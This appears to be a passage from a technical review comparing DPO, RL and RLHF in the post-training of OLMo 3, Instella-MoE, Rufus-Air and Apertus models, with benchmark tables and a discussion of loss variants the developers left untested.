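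The first evidence comes from a 7B Think model, with scores averaged over ten tests. The SFT model scored 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that the chosen answers were weaker than the data the model had already learned from, so imitating them no longer helped. If so, the useful signal came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

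The second question was whether DPO still helped when run before RL, and in single runs it did. On ten tests, the 7B model scored 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RL, and 74.1 after all three. DPO also raised the chance that at least one of up to 32 attempts at a competition problem was correct, so it did more than make the model's existing solutions more reliable.

DPO training ran for one pass over the preference pairs, with a search over the learning rate and the number of pairs, because stopping early turned out to matter. The table gives scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model, which was also trained with RL.

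| | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| GPQA | 45.8 → 48.6 → 46.2 | 30.0 → 37.9 → 40.4 | 41.3 → 47.9 → 48.6 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

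DPO produced most of the AlpacaEval gains, and RL then reversed some of them on both Instruct models. On IFEval, DPO on fixed pairs did not help at either model size, and neither did offline DPO on Apertus 1.5 8B.

### Instella-MoE and Rufus-Air

AMD's Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small sub-networks called experts. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, reused 150,000 of the OLMo 3 Think pairs for DPO, with a β of 5 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸.

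At first, the model was less accurate after DPO than after SFT, although the same recipe did not cause this problem on an ordinary model. The team suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, which they had set up for much higher learning rates. DPO changed the top expert for 54% of tokens with these mechanisms on, but only 5% with them off. With them off, DPO also raised the average score on 12 tests from 71.6 to 72.7. But IFEval fell from 81.5 to 77.1, before a later RL and distillation stage raised it to 83.7.

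Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no DPO. The team started from the public 106-billion-parameter base model GLM-4.5-Air and ran SFT, six RL stages and then RLHF. They ordered the RL stages largely from the rewards hardest to game, mathematics and coding checks, to the easiest, an open-ended preference reward. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%.

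This last stage serves much the same purpose as online DPO in Apertus, which also uses a judge to improve open-ended responses after RL on checkable tasks. Rufus-Air beat the developer's own release of GLM-4.5-Air on all but one of the reported benchmarks. The two models differ in data and in every stage of training, so the result does not show that RL works better than DPO.

### What the developers left untested

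The Apertus sweeps cover standard, length-normalised and online DPO, the OLMo team varied the learning rate and the amount of data, and AMD changed the load balancing. None of these comparisons includes a robust, self-play, token-level or stepwise loss, so the absence of these variants from finished models is not evidence that they failed.

One likely reason is the extra tuning, since a loss with its own constant multiplies the number of settings to try. Testing three candidate flip rates in the 60-run Apertus sweep, for example, would bring it to 180 runs. The study of 20 losses on one small model found no statistically significant gain over DPO, so developers have little reason to run the larger sweep.

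Robust losses also have less to correct in this data. For the offline Apertus pairs, 24 models answered every prompt, a judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. The chosen answers averaged 4.9 and the rejected ones 1.1, so random mistakes by the judge would rarely reverse a label. A consistent bias could still affect the labels, and conservative and robust DPO would not correct it because they assume random flips. The judge, Qwen3-235B, was one of the 24 models and supplied 21.6% of the chosen answers, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it favoured its own writing.

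Like the self-play method SPPO, online DPO uses fresh samples and a judge, but it does not use SPPO's squared loss. For reasoning, the Apertus, OLMo 3 and Rufus-Air teams used RL on problems whose answers a program can check, which avoids the step labels that Step-DPO needs. Dutulescu and colleagues, who were outside the OLMo project, tested token weights on OLMo 3 7B and gained about a point over DPO with GAW-PO.
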